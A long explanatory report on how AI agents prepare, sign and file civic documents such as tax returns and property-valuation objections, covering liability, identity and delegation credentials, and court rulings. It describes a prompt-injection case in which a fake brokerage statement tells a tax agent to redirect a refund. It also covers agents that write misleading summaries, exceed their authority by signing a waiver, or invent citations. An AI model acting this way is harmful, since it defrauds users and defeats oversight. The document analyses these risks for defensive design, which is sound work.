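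These cases fit Ruth imperfectly, since nobody who prepared the forms for Puente or Squires had made anything up. In *United States v. Yermian*, a 1984 Supreme Court case, another person typed the false answers, but the text on FindLaw shows that the defendant had supplied them himself and checked the typed form for errors before certifying it. The Court held that he could be guilty without knowing that the form would go to a federal agency, though he did have to know that the answers were false. Someone who trusts a program that has usually been right has a better defence than any of these men, but that defence weakens each time she catches a mistake.

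The declaration on a federal income tax return includes the words "I have examined this return". A taxpayer who signs without reading a return prepared by an agent can't blame the agent for that statement. She may not know that the agent invented a fact, but she knows she hasn't examined the return. Even if she isn't prosecuted, she still owes the tax on any deduction she wasn't entitled to.

### Acts that only the person can perform

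Ruth can let somebody else write and send her letter to the IRS, but she must perform some acts herself. Under section 3.04(3) of the Restatement, an agent's performance of a personal act does not count as the principal's, and other law decides which acts are personal. Besides voting, the standard examples are taking an oath, making a will and giving sworn testimony. A signed declaration under section 1746 can't replace a deposition (testimony on oath outside the courtroom), an oath of office, or an oath that the law requires a person to take before a particular official.

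Witnesses must give their own testimony because the court wants to hear what they know, and one person can't swear to what another saw. AI agents weaken this reason somewhat. If an agent has access to a woman's calendar, messages and door-lock records, its data might show how often her niece stayed more accurately than her own memory does. But the court can look at those records directly, without treating the agent as a witness. Cross-examining the agent would tell the court little about whether the woman is honest, and nobody could punish the agent for perjury.

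An oath of office is a promise and a will is a choice, so the need for personal knowledge doesn't explain why people must make them themselves. The usual reason given for wills, that the choice should reflect the person's own judgement, can't be the whole explanation, because people delegate important judgements all the time. Under a broad power of attorney, for example, Paul could sell Ruth's house while she is alive. A likelier reason is that Ruth could dismiss Paul and sue him over a bad sale, but she would no longer be there to object when a will he made for her took effect.

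An act can require a person's own judgement without requiring that person to carry it out physically. The Uniform Probate Code, a model statute on wills and estates, lets someone else sign a will in the name of the person making it, if the helper does so in that person's conscious presence and at their direction. Software that enters a choice a person has just made is much like that helper, but a rule requiring personal judgement is meant to prevent anyone else, including software, from making the choice.

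A third reason is protection from pressure. Witnesses make it harder, though not impossible, for a relative to dictate a will. AI agents could help, because Ruth could privately ask one to explain the effects of the will her brother keeps recommending. But an agent with the power to sign would increase the risk, because anyone with her phone could have it sign without a witness. Witnesses also couldn't detect the hidden influence of developers that worries Lee.

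These reasons apply to some parts of a document more than others. The interest figure on Ruth's tax return doesn't require her personal knowledge, since the bank's statement is better evidence than her memory. But her knowledge does matter when the return asks who sleeps in the spare room. A rule that she must personally approve the whole return helps keep that answer accurate only if she notices it.

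### Do people check what they approve?

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for themselves. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it missed the event more often than those working without one. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice even though accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

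Consent screens get even less attention. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick sign-up button, and 98% missed clauses in the terms of service under which they would share their data with the National Security Agency and give up their first-born child as payment. People probably read a statement about their own home more carefully than website boilerplate, but an approval button at the end of a long form looks a lot like the ones people have learned to click without reading.

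Signing a form at the top, before filling it in, does not seem to make people answer more honestly. A much-cited 2012 paper reported that it did, but most of the same researchers later failed to reproduce the effect, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 over fabricated data.

Court filings provide evidence from real documents that carry penalties. A lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into it. Generative AI sometimes produces citations to cases that don't exist, and a signer can catch these by looking them up. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) put the worldwide total at 712 in late December 2025, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations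 in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put it at 2,334 by November 23, 2026.

Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of these cases involve people representing themselves. The legal data company Vaquill counted the 1,492 US entries in October 2026 and found 885 from self-represented people and 587 involving lawyers. The lawyers' entries had risen from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. Courts had imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587, and where courts ordered a payment, the median was $3,000. Self-represented people often receive only a warning. In one Social Security case in Charlotin's list, the court found two fabricated exhibits or submissions, warned the claimant and allowed a new filing.

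Judges have applied the idea behind Puente's conviction to lawyers who file AI-invented citations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, the court fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 and based its finding of bad faith partly on "acts of conscious avoidance". Circumstances can also affect the penalty. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware federal judge found three lawyers at fault over AI-invented authorities in a brief but fined only two. The third had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway.

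According to Robert, the number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and doesn't consider the problem a major one given how many cases courts handle. The list can't be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody knows how many people used AI and checked its work properly. It also gives little reason to think that signers have become more careful. If the models have improved but signers check their output no more carefully, the remaining errors will reach the court just as easily.

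Anyone can look up a lawyer's citation, but no database records who sleeps in Ruth's spare room, so only she can reliably check what is said about it. Invented facts have already reached the courts. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a filing in which ChatGPT had made up police testimony, though in that case the trial record could expose the mistake.

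### What an agent does when it is time to sign

Developers have mostly treated signing as one of many actions that might need a person's permission. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes how the company's early browser agent refuses high-risk tasks and asks for confirmation before critical actions. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained that agent's successor to ask before finalising anything that affects the outside world, such as a purchase or an email. On sensitive websites, a "watch mode" pauses the work if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. The agent is supposed to refuse some tasks, including transfers between financial accounts.

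OpenAI tested how reliably the agent did this:

| Behaviour tested | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Asked before a relevant action | 91.0%, which OpenAI considers an underestimate |
| Asked before completing a financial transaction | 100% |
| Asked before sending a high-stakes communication | 99.9% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers | 89.0% |

The refusal rate was lower than the 98% that one earlier version of Operator had scored. For Ruth, the differences among the first three rows matter more. The critical actions in the test were payments, important messages and changes to document permissions. They did not include signing a government declaration, so whether the agent asks Ruth before clicking "Submit objection" depends largely on whether it treats that step as critical. Newer models may well do better than these 2025 figures, but the figures measure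 only whether the agent asked or refused, not whether the user read anything before she answered.

The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that the user can take over the browser and that the agent can hand control to the user, which would let Ruth type her own name and press the button. It also records that when the agent asks for feedback and gets none, it can proceed automatically in some cases. That default may be fine for choosing a restaurant, but it would be a poor one for a sworn statement, because a person's silence shouldn't count as a signature.

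OpenAI's current guide for developers, whose examples use GPT-6 models, advises them to ask for approval before making changes and to check the saved result before reporting success. Its booking demo fills in a reservation and stops for approval before submitting it. In another sample, which creates a visitor's badge, the "confirmation" is a few lines of code that permit one name and one button. This is a sensible safeguard for a badge, but a log entry reading "confirmed" may mean only that one program checked another. A third sample checks again immediately before clicking, in case the page has changed since approval. Civic filings need the same precaution, because otherwise the agent could change Ruth's letter after she approves it and before she signs it.

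A confirmation step can also work against the user. Proskauer explains that under UETA, a person's remedies for an error depend partly on whether there was a procedure for catching it, such as a human check of a transaction the AI had completed. Proskauer also expects people who get used to their tools to start approving transactions without examining them. A user might then lose a remedy by answering a prompt out of habit.

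### Approving a document or approving its facts

An agency can reduce this problem by rewriting the form, as the government did with the gun form that Squires signed. The original certification cited two federal statutes without explaining what they prohibited, and the court thought that many lawyers would not have understood it without research. Six months after the law took effect, the government issued a revised form that listed the facts being certified, including that the signer had not been convicted of a serious crime, was not a fugitive and was not addicted to certain drugs. Someone who signs the new version is much more likely to notice a false statement and has a much weaker excuse for missing one.

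Courts are moving in the same direction with AI. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule under which filers must verify that the legal authorities in their filings "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer's signature already implied this, but the rule states explicitly what she must check.

An agent could do this for Ruth by asking her to approve each factual statement in a document separately. This would work well for the letter to the IRS, which has two or three claims about the room. For a tax return with hundreds of entries, it would bring back the tedium that led her to use the agent, and by the fortieth box she would probably be ticking without reading. A better design would sort the statements by source. Ruth could approve figures copied from a bank or employer as a group, with the documents attached, and the agent would stop only for facts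 that it had inferred or that only Ruth could know.

The wording of those questions also affects her answers. "Nobody sleeps in the room. Correct?" invites a yes, while "Who has slept in the room this year?" makes her remember her niece, and she answers it before the agent has written a sentence for her to agree with.

Even if Ruth carefully approves each statement, she can check only what the agent included. If it had left out the sentence about sleeping and given only the dimensions of the room and the days she works in it, every line might be true and the deduction still wrong. The IRS can prevent this better than the agent can, by asking directly whether anyone uses the room for anything else.

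## How a government system learns who is acting for whom

The IRS can ask who else uses Ruth's spare room, but its computers can't detect whether she or her agent typed the answer. Agencies designed their websites to check that the right person has logged in. A login is much weaker evidence of who is acting once that person has handed the session to another person or an AI agent.

### Logging in as oneself

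An agency that puts tax records online has to establish that the person opening an account is Ruth, a process called identity proofing. At each later login, she authenticates with a password, a code from her phone, a hardware key or another authenticator.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (fourth revision, July 2025) set the US federal rules for identity proofing, which establishes who a person is, and authentication, which checks that the same person is logging in. They also cover federation, in which one organisation checks the login and vouches for the user to others. Each of the three has three assurance levels, and an agency chooses among them according to how much harm a mistake could do.

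| Stage | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity proofing | Basic check of the applicant's details and evidence | Stronger evidence, and a check that it belongs to the applicant | A trained employee meets the applicant in person and records a biometric, such as a fingerprint |
| Authentication | One factor is enough, such as a password | Two different factors, such as a password and a code | Two factors, including a hardware key that nobody can copy and that resists fake login pages |
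| Federation | The identity provider sends the service a signed statement about the user | Extra protection against someone slipping in a stolen or forged statement | The user also proves directly to the service that she holds a particular key |

The revision also responds to AI-assisted fraud. NIST's slide deck on the changes, *Digital Identity Guidelines Rev 4*, lists new protections against deepfakes and against injection, in which an attacker feeds false video into the identity-proofing software instead of showing a face to the camera.

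All these checks concern people. The guidelines don't specifically address machines that authenticate to each other, or software that uses a service's programming interface on someone's behalf. Ruth could pass every check at the highest level without the county learning anything about her agent.

### What the service sees when an agent borrows a login

Suppose Ruth signs in to the county portal at 9:02 with her password and a code, then lets the agent take over the browser. At 9:06 the agent accepts the county's offer. The county's log records both actions as Ruth's. A hardware key would give the county better evidence that Ruth signed in, but no better evidence of who accepted the offer, because the portal checks identity only at sign-in.

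A website may have little evidence of whether a user or an AI agent is acting. For example, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the optional assistant in Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them off for analysis. The assistant's clicks then reach the website from the user's browser, under the user's account.

When an agent impersonates its user, the service can't enforce any separate limits on the agent. The portal gives Ruth's account the right to read her file, object, settle and waive an appeal, and the agent inherits all these rights. She may have told the agent never to waive anything, but that instruction exists only in their chat. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, call such limits one-sided. The company running the agent can also block certain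 pages or actions, but the service isn't told about the restriction, so it can't help enforce it.

Accountability suffers in a similar way. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, describes how services often log an agent's request exactly as they would log the user's own. If Ruth tells the county that her agent signed the waiver, the county can't tell from such records whether the agent did or whether she signed it herself and is now blaming the software.

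Better password storage doesn't tell a shop or an agency that software is acting. When Amazon blocked Meta's assistant Muse from its shop in September 2026, it complained that Muse appeared to capture customers' credentials and did not identify itself while browsing. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Meta's earlier assurance that Muse uses passwords from secure storage without seeing them. If that works as described, it would answer the complaint about credentials but not the one about identification.

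An agent could announce itself in the line of text that every browser sends to identify its type. South and colleagues consider this insufficient because the website cannot verify the line. A malicious program could copy it, and an agent posing as a person could leave it out.

### Registers that record who may act for whom

People acting for others created much the same problem, and some governments dealt with it by building registers of who may act for whom. A register entry is roughly the online equivalent of a paper power of attorney.

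In the Netherlands, people sign in to public services with a national login, DigiD. A related system, DigiD Machtigen, lets one person authorise another to use a particular service for them, such as filing an income tax return. If Ruth and her brother Paul lived there, Paul would sign in with his own DigiD and choose to act for her. The tax office would know that Paul had signed in, that he was acting for Ruth, and that she had agreed. She could withdraw the permission without changing her password. She couldn't name an AI agent in Paul's place, because a representative who signs in this way needs a DigiD, and only people can have one.

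Australia's Relationship Authorisation Manager covers people who act for businesses. They sign in with myID, the government's identity app, and the register shows which businesses they may represent. A business can also obtain a machine credential, which its accounting program uses to send reports to the tax office. A person with authority in the business has to set this up, and the program files in the business's name. The credential identifies an installation of software that belongs to a known business, but it doesn't make the program a representative and can't include a limit such as "one return, this year". The register doesn't cover private individuals who want help with their own returns.

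The European Union is adding a digital wallet, an app that stores people's proof of identity and other official documents and lets them choose which to show. Under a 2024 regulation that revised eIDAS, the EU's law on electronic identification, every member state must offer at least one wallet by late December 2026. Public services that require an electronic login will have to accept wallets from any member state.

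The original eIDAS rules provided for a person who represents a company, and the revised regulation adds a person who represents another person. It also requires member states to make powers and mandates checkable against official records, where such records exist. A Dutch daughter could therefore in principle prove to a Belgian office that she acts for her father, though this depends on how well each country records such mandates. The representative of a company or a person must be a natural person, which rules out an AI agent. The wallet is also supposed to stay under its user's sole control. An agent could prepare a request for information from the wallet, but letting it approve the request too would defeat much of the purpose of that control.

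### Credentials that name the person and the agent

South and colleagues propose building something similar for software from two protocols that most people have used, OAuth and OpenID Connect. OAuth lets one service use another on a person's behalf without her password. For example, when a calendar app needs someone's flight times, the airline asks the traveller for permission and gives the app a token, a short digital record that the app presents with each request. OpenID Connect adds information about the user. Many "Sign in with Google" buttons use it to let an identity provider check the login and tell the website who signed in.

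Their framework uses three tokens:

- The user's ID token is the one from an ordinary login. The identity provider signs it.
- The agent-ID token identifies the AI agent and can describe its abilities and limits. South and colleagues imagine a medical agent that can't process video but logs in as a doctor, misses a recorded assessment and produces a diagnosis without it. A portal that knew about the limit could have called for a human review.
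- The delegation token connects the two. Ruth signs it, and it contains a hash of each of the other tokens, a short string computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters them. It also sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether Ruth has revoked it.

To set this up, Ruth signs in to her identity provider, registers the agent there and signs the delegation token. The provider could register the agent in the background when she first creates it.

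South's paper for the OpenID Foundation describes a related pattern in which a single access token contains both identities. The "sub" (subject) field identifies the user, and the "act" (actor) field identifies the agent. A service that receives the token can record that the agent acted with Ruth's authorisation. If the agent uses Ruth's login instead, the service receives only her identity.

Specifying what an agent may do is harder than identifying whom it acts for. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks ("contest my valuation") from limits on resources ("read these two files, and do not open that page"). Task limits are easier to state in plain language, but a language model has to interpret them, and it may make mistakes or be manipulated by deceptive input. An ordinary program can enforce resource limits with complete reliability, so South and colleagues recommend using them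 as the foundation. A model can translate the user's request into formal rules for the user to review before they take effect, though they acknowledge that the user may miss subtle errors in the translation.

### "File my 2026 return, once, before 15 April"

Suppose Ruth gives her agent this instruction in January 2027. A hypothetical delegation token for it could look like this:

```
{
  "iss": "Ruth",
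  "sub": "Ruth",
  "act": { "sub": "tax agent 7F3C" },
  "aud": "IRS filing service",
  "action": "submit_original_return",
  "form": "1040",
  "tax_year": 2026,
  "max_accepted": 1,
  "exp": "2027-04-15 00:00, Washington time",
  "may_redelegate": false,
  "user_token_hash": "c41b...",
  "agent_token_hash": "09ae...",
  "revocation_check": "Ruth's identity provider",
  "jti": "5521-A"
}
signed with Ruth's private key
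```

The short field names are standard. "iss" is the issuer, "aud" is the service that may accept the token, "exp" is the expiry and "jti" is a serial number. The longer names are made up for this example, and agencies and software companies would have to agree on them before such a token could work.

Even this simple sentence needed interpreting. Taken literally, "before 15 April" ends the permission when 15 April begins, but that is normally the last day for filing, and Ruth may have meant to include it. "Once" could mean one attempt or one accepted return. The IRS rejects electronic returns for errors such as a mistyped name, so with a limit of one attempt, the agent might not be allowed to resend a rejected return. "My return" might include the state return. Ruth probably won't read the code, so the agent should tell her in plain English that it may try again after a rejection, that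 it can't file her state return, and that its permission expires at the end of 14 April.

In March the agent sends the finished return with all three tokens. The filing service would check them in roughly this order:

1. It verifies the identity provider's signature on Ruth's ID token, and checks that her login met the assurance level it requires for filing.
2. It verifies the agent-ID token and makes the agent prove that it holds the matching private key. Someone who had merely copied the tokens would fail here.
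3. It verifies Ruth's signature on the delegation token, using a public key that her identity provider vouches for. It then recomputes the two hashes, which prevents anyone from attaching her permission to a different agent.
4. It compares the submission with the permission. This is an original Form 1040 for 2026, and the token names this service as the recipient.
5. It checks the date and asks the identity provider whether Ruth has revoked the token.
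6. It looks up serial number 5521-A, finds no accepted return against it, and reserves it while processing this one. Without the reservation, two copies arriving at the same moment could both get through.

If the return passes, the service records Ruth as the taxpayer and agent 7F3C as the sender. If the agent also tries to amend her 2025 return, the request fails at step 4, even though Ruth could make the amendment with her own login. A county that accepted such credentials could have stopped the waiver the same way if Ruth's token had listed objections but not settlements.

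Revocation is harder than the list suggests. Suppose Ruth revokes her agent's authority on 10 March. A service that contacts the identity provider before every filing will refuse the agent from then on. But filing then stops whenever the provider is down, and the provider learns which services her agent visits. South and colleagues consider this a serious privacy risk because a provider could build a profile of a person from her agents' activity. That profile would be sensitive for someone applying for food stamps or disability benefits. Verifiable credentials, a web standard for signed records that a holder can present without going through a central provider, would reveal less. But services would need extra work to match the revocation tools that OpenID Connect already has.

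An agency could also subscribe to revocation notices, which the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework delivers in close to real time, according to South's paper. Because a notice may still arrive late, the paper recommends limiting how many times an agent can use a credential as well as how long it lasts. A runaway program can do a great deal of damage in an hour, but a credential valid for one filing allows at most one unwanted return.

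Passing work to other agents makes this harder. Ruth's agent might ask a second agent to fetch her brokerage statements. The second agent should get permission to read those statements and nothing else (a restriction called scope attenuation), and the brokerage should be able to trace that permission back to Ruth. In one method, Token Exchange, the agent asks a central server for a token with fewer permissions, which keeps control in one place but adds a delay. Token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits let the agent add restrictions without contacting anyone, but Ruth then has no immediate way to cancel the copies her agent has handed out.

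Cancelling a permission doesn't undo what has already happened under it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of research in this field, notes that a second agent may keep working after the first has changed its plan, and that an agent can still hold saved data after losing the right to read the source. It also describes how an agent that gets no reply and tries again may repeat an act that had succeeded, a hazard that matters for filing deadlines. The IRS can use a return's serial number to refuse a duplicate. For civic acts, a sensible default would be to let an agent delegate research to other agents but never the final submission, as the token above does.

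### What a valid credential cannot show

A return could pass every check in the example even if Ruth would not have approved it. She might have told her agent to claim the spare room only for the months when she met clients there, and the agent might have claimed it for the whole year. The credential shows that she authorised this agent to send this kind of form, but not that the agent understood her instructions.

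It also doesn't show that the agent was still working for her. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. Suppose a fake brokerage statement in Ruth's inbox contains an instruction for tax software to replace the bank account for refunds. If her agent follows it, the IRS will receive one original Form 1040 for 2026 from the right agent before the deadline, but the form will direct her refund to a thief's account.

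Zhou and Zhang propose separating information that may influence a decision from information that may grant permission. The statement may supply a dividend figure, but nothing in it should be able to change where the refund goes. To enforce this, the software must track where each piece of information came from and what each source may affect. Formal limits also help, because a hijacked agent can't act outside them. They don't protect the refund, though, since the account number is part of the form the agent is allowed to send.

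A tighter design ties permission to one exact document. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe such a scheme for payments in *Provable Authority*, and their company, ChainIT, sells it. The system computes a hash, or digest, from the payer, the payee, the amount, the destination and other details. Once a human approves the digest, the system issues a short-lived credential that works only once, for that transaction. If anyone changes the account number afterwards, the digest no longer matches and the payment fails.

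In Ruth's case, the agent would finish the return and then ask for approval on her phone, outside the browser session it controls. The OpenID Foundation's protocol for such requests, Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication, lets an agent continue other work while it waits for an answer. Her phone might show "Refund of $1,840 to account ending 2207". A thief could no longer change the account after she approved it.

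If the thief had changed the account earlier, the phone would show the thief's account, and Ruth would have to notice that it wasn't hers. The phone should take its figures from the return itself, because a hijacked agent could write a reassuring summary of a fraudulent form. Blackburn and colleagues mention a similar failure among humans, in which two people properly approve a payment on a screen that doesn't match the file their company then sends. Even if the phone matches the return exactly, the return may still contain invented facts.

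Requiring an exact digest also rules out permission in advance. In January there is no return to compute the digest from, so an agent that was going to submit alone has to come back for approval. Google's Agent Payments Protocol is meant to keep some of the convenience. As South describes it, the user first signs a general instruction, the Intent Mandate. The agent may then create a second record for the specific purchase, the Cart Mandate, on the user's behalf, but only if the purchase precisely meets the conditions the user set. Ruth could require that every figure come from an employer or a bank and that the refund go to her usual account. This would work tolerably for a simple return with no deductions to judge, but she would still be declaring, under penalty of perjury, that she had examined a return she hadn't seen.

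### The missing plumbing

Most of the parts exist, but they don't yet form a system that a citizen could use. South's October 2025 paper found that current OAuth methods work well when one organisation controls everything, as when a company's assistant reads the company's own files, but may fall short when an agent crosses from one organisation to another. Ruth's case always involves such a crossing, because one company makes her agent, another may check her identity, and a government office receives the form.

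Proposals for closing this gap include an OAuth extension for agents that act on behalf of users and a version of OpenID Connect for agents. In November 2026, Zhou and Zhang still described the leading industry protocols for connecting agents to tools and to each other as handling authentication but only coarse permissions. Finer controls, such as binding an approval to one operation, come mainly from research systems. NIST's 2026 concept paper on agent identity contains no specification that agencies could implement.

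Agents that click through ordinary web pages bypass the controls that services built into their programming interfaces. Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force, would let an agent's operator attach a cryptographic signature to each request, so that a website could verify which company's software is visiting. Cloudflare, which protects many websites from unwanted traffic, is among the companies working on it. If Ruth's agent used it, the county would know which company's agent was visiting but would have no evidence of what Ruth had authorised.

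In September 2026, Jonathon Thorpe, deputy head of Services Australia, which pays benefits and runs Medicare, said that dealing with people's own AI agents quickly runs into problems with proving who someone is. Information Age quotes him as saying that "we don't have the plumbing necessary for agentic identity", particularly for consumers and citizens. He expected someone to solve the problem. Australia already has a register for people who represent businesses, so his remark suggests that little of that system carries over to a private person with an AI agent.

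Thorpe also asked what responsibility the government would have if someone set up an agent without appropriate guardrails. A delegation credential would at least show what limits the person had set. If Ruth's credential had allowed waivers, the county could say it relied on her signed permission. If it had excluded them and the county had accepted one anyway, she would have a much better case than she has now.

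### When a website forbids agents

Ruth's permission may not be enough if the site's owner objects. The leading US dispute concerns shopping. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The CFAA penalises anyone who gets information by accessing a protected computer without authorisation.

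Amazon had a useful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where the Ninth Circuit held that a website could revoke another company's access even though users had willingly shared their logins with it. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had yet applied this holding to AI agents. In March 2026 a federal district judge did so, ordering Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon customers' accounts. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) summarises her view that continued access may be unlawful when a site prohibits agents, even if the user has agreed. Ballard Spahr (2026) explains that the order never took effect because the courts put it on hold during the appeal.

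On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. According to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the court held that it is the user who accesses Amazon's computers and that Comet's assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. In September the court refused Amazon's request to block Comet again (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

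The court found that Perplexity had not accessed the site at all, so, as ZwillGen points out, it did not need to decide whether Perplexity was authorised. The ruling therefore does not establish that a user's consent overrides a site's refusal. The result also depended on Comet working through the customer's own device, and a court might treat an agent differently if it runs a browser on its maker's servers and logs in from there. The decision binds federal courts only in the western states, and it leaves open claims against Perplexity under other laws.

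The ruling may have helped users less than it helped Perplexity. A footnote in the ruling preserves Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service for users, and the legal scholar Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. The ruling fits the view that software is the user's instrument. On that view, if Ruth's agent visits a site that bans agents, the visit and any breach of the terms are hers.

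The case continues in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, 2026. In it, Amazon relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin quotes Amazon's argument that apps that make purchases for customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part.

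That argument is weaker for a public office. A customer who dislikes Amazon's policy can shop elsewhere, but only one county values Ruth's house, and her right to object usually has a deadline. Someone who can't manage the portal because of a disability may be unable to object without an agent. But the county can't tell a careful agent from a hijacked one and may have to deal with whatever the agent files, so it could reasonably require agents to identify themselves and refuse to accept waivers from them. A complete ban is harder to justify unless the county offers another route that people like Ruth can use.

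South and colleagues suggest that websites could sort their visitors with robots.txt, a file many sites use to list the pages automated programs should avoid. The file has no legal force, but it could also direct agents to a separate entrance where they present their credentials. The county could then keep out bulk data collectors, leave its ordinary pages to people, and take objections from identified agents at the separate entrance.

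A ban may also push agents towards impersonation. If a county blocked every visitor that identified itself as software, it would still admit agents that logged in as the people they were acting for, as the agent that signed Ruth's waiver did.

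## Preparing, signing and filing a tax return

Software companies have worked on the federal income tax return more than on Ruth's other three tasks. By spring 2026, several were selling agents that read a person's documents and filled in the official forms. But before the return counts as filed, Ruth has to sign it, and an authorised e-file provider, a company the IRS has approved to transmit returns, has to send it. The IRS wrote its rules for signing and sending returns with human taxpayers and tax professionals in mind.

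### From a folder of documents to an accepted return

Ruth's folder for the year contains forms from her clients, her bank and the company that processes her card payments, along with receipts and last year's return. Preparing the new return starts with copying the right figures from these papers, then asking her about anything the papers leave out, such as how she uses the spare room.

Perplexity's Computer for Taxes reads uploaded documents, asks follow-up questions and drafts a federal return for subscribers who pay $17 a month, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Launches AI Agent That Drafts Tax Returns* (2026). PYMNTS journalists tested it for *Can AI Do Your Taxes?* by uploading a W-2, the form on which an employer reports wages. The agent went through about 20 steps. It asked for a Social Security number partway through and carried on when they refused to give one. The finished return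 showed a balance $66 lower than a human-prepared version, and either could have contained a mistake. Some early users complained of missed state deductions, and several went back to ordinary tax software.

TaxGPT sells its agent to accountants. Accounting Today's *TaxGPT AI agent aims to complete the whole tax return* describes how the agent opens the firm's own tax program in a browser, clicks through the menus and types in figures as an employee would. A second agent compares the return with the source documents and lists items that might interest an auditor. The accountant resolves these items and has to submit the return herself.

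Agents often pass the calculation to a tax engine, a conventional program in which developers have written out the tax rules. An engine always gives the same answer for the same figures, whereas a language model may not. Thomson Reuters' agents gather documents and prepare the entries, but the company's *AI-native tax preparation* explains that every calculation runs through an engine that the IRS has approved for e-filing. Anthropic's Claude can also use an outside engine. Anthropic's *Aiwyn Tax (formerly Column Tax)* describes a connector that takes a person's tax documents and returns a completed Form 1040, the main federal return, as a PDF.

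Ruth can't e-file a PDF because the IRS accepts electronic returns as XML, a format that labels each figure so that a computer can read it. The IRS gives the specifications to software developers through a secure portal, so a general-purpose agent has to work through someone else's approved software. Computer for Taxes doesn't e-file the return it drafts, so Ruth would have to copy the draft into a consumer tax program or have a browser agent do it. A company called Instead has built an agent into its own tax platform and reports approvals from the IRS and 48 states.

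Sources differ on how much work tax agents leave for humans. Watson (2026), writing from an accounting firm's point of view in *AI Tax Prep in 2026*, says the tools are "not really end-to-end yet". Established tax programs run their own calculations and consistency checks on whatever an agent supplies, so the firm still has to do the last part. OpenAI's *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* is more enthusiastic, describing a pilot in which Tax AI processed 7,000 returns at accounting firms, saved practitioners about a third of their preparation time and drafted returns with "up to 97% accuracy". The 97% is a best case, and practitioners reviewed the drafts.

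After a return is transmitted, the IRS sends an acknowledgement that it has accepted or rejected the return. An agent that reports "filed" as soon as it transmits the return may be wrong, and Ruth may not find out until after the deadline. For accepted returns, the acknowledgement also shows whether the signature came from an online filer or through a tax practitioner. The IRS lists no code for an AI agent, so Ruth would presumably appear as an online filer even if the agent had entered all the information.

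She might ask the agent to find a tax firm to file her return, but the agent would have trouble checking the firm's credentials. According to the Electronic Tax Administration Advisory Committee's *Annual Report to Congress* (2026), the only easy way to verify the number that identifies an e-filing firm or a paid preparer is to ask the user for it. Fraudsters can steal or forge these numbers. The committee, which advises the IRS, wants a system that confirms them in real time.

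### A signature made of five digits

People who file with their own software sign with a Self-Select PIN, which can be any five digits they choose except 00000. They also enter their date of birth and either last year's adjusted gross income (their income after certain deductions) or the PIN they used last year, according to the IRS's *Topic no. 255, Signing your return electronically*.

This PIN works more like a typed name than a bank card PIN. The IRS doesn't know it in advance, Ruth can change it every year, and two taxpayers may choose the same one. To verify that the filer is Ruth, the IRS relies mainly on last year's income, and it rejects the return if that figure is wrong. If the date of birth doesn't match, the IRS still accepts the return and reports the mismatch in the acknowledgement.

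An agent preparing Ruth's return may need last year's return to carry forward a loss or to see how she has been writing off the cost of her equipment. That return also shows last year's income, which the identity check depends on, and her date of birth is probably somewhere else in her files. The check can stop a stranger who knows only her name and Social Security number, but not an agent that has read her papers. A person who has never filed before enters zero for last year's income, so an agent filing for that person wouldn't need an old return to pass the check.

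Ruth could get an Identity Protection PIN, a six-digit number that the IRS issues to a taxpayer and replaces every year. The check would then use the PIN instead of last year's income. This year's PIN isn't on last year's return, so if she keeps it to herself and types it in at the end, the agent can't file without her. The IRS issues these PINs to prevent identity theft, but one would also give Ruth a crude way to approve the return. It would fail if the agent could open the letter or online account that contains the number.

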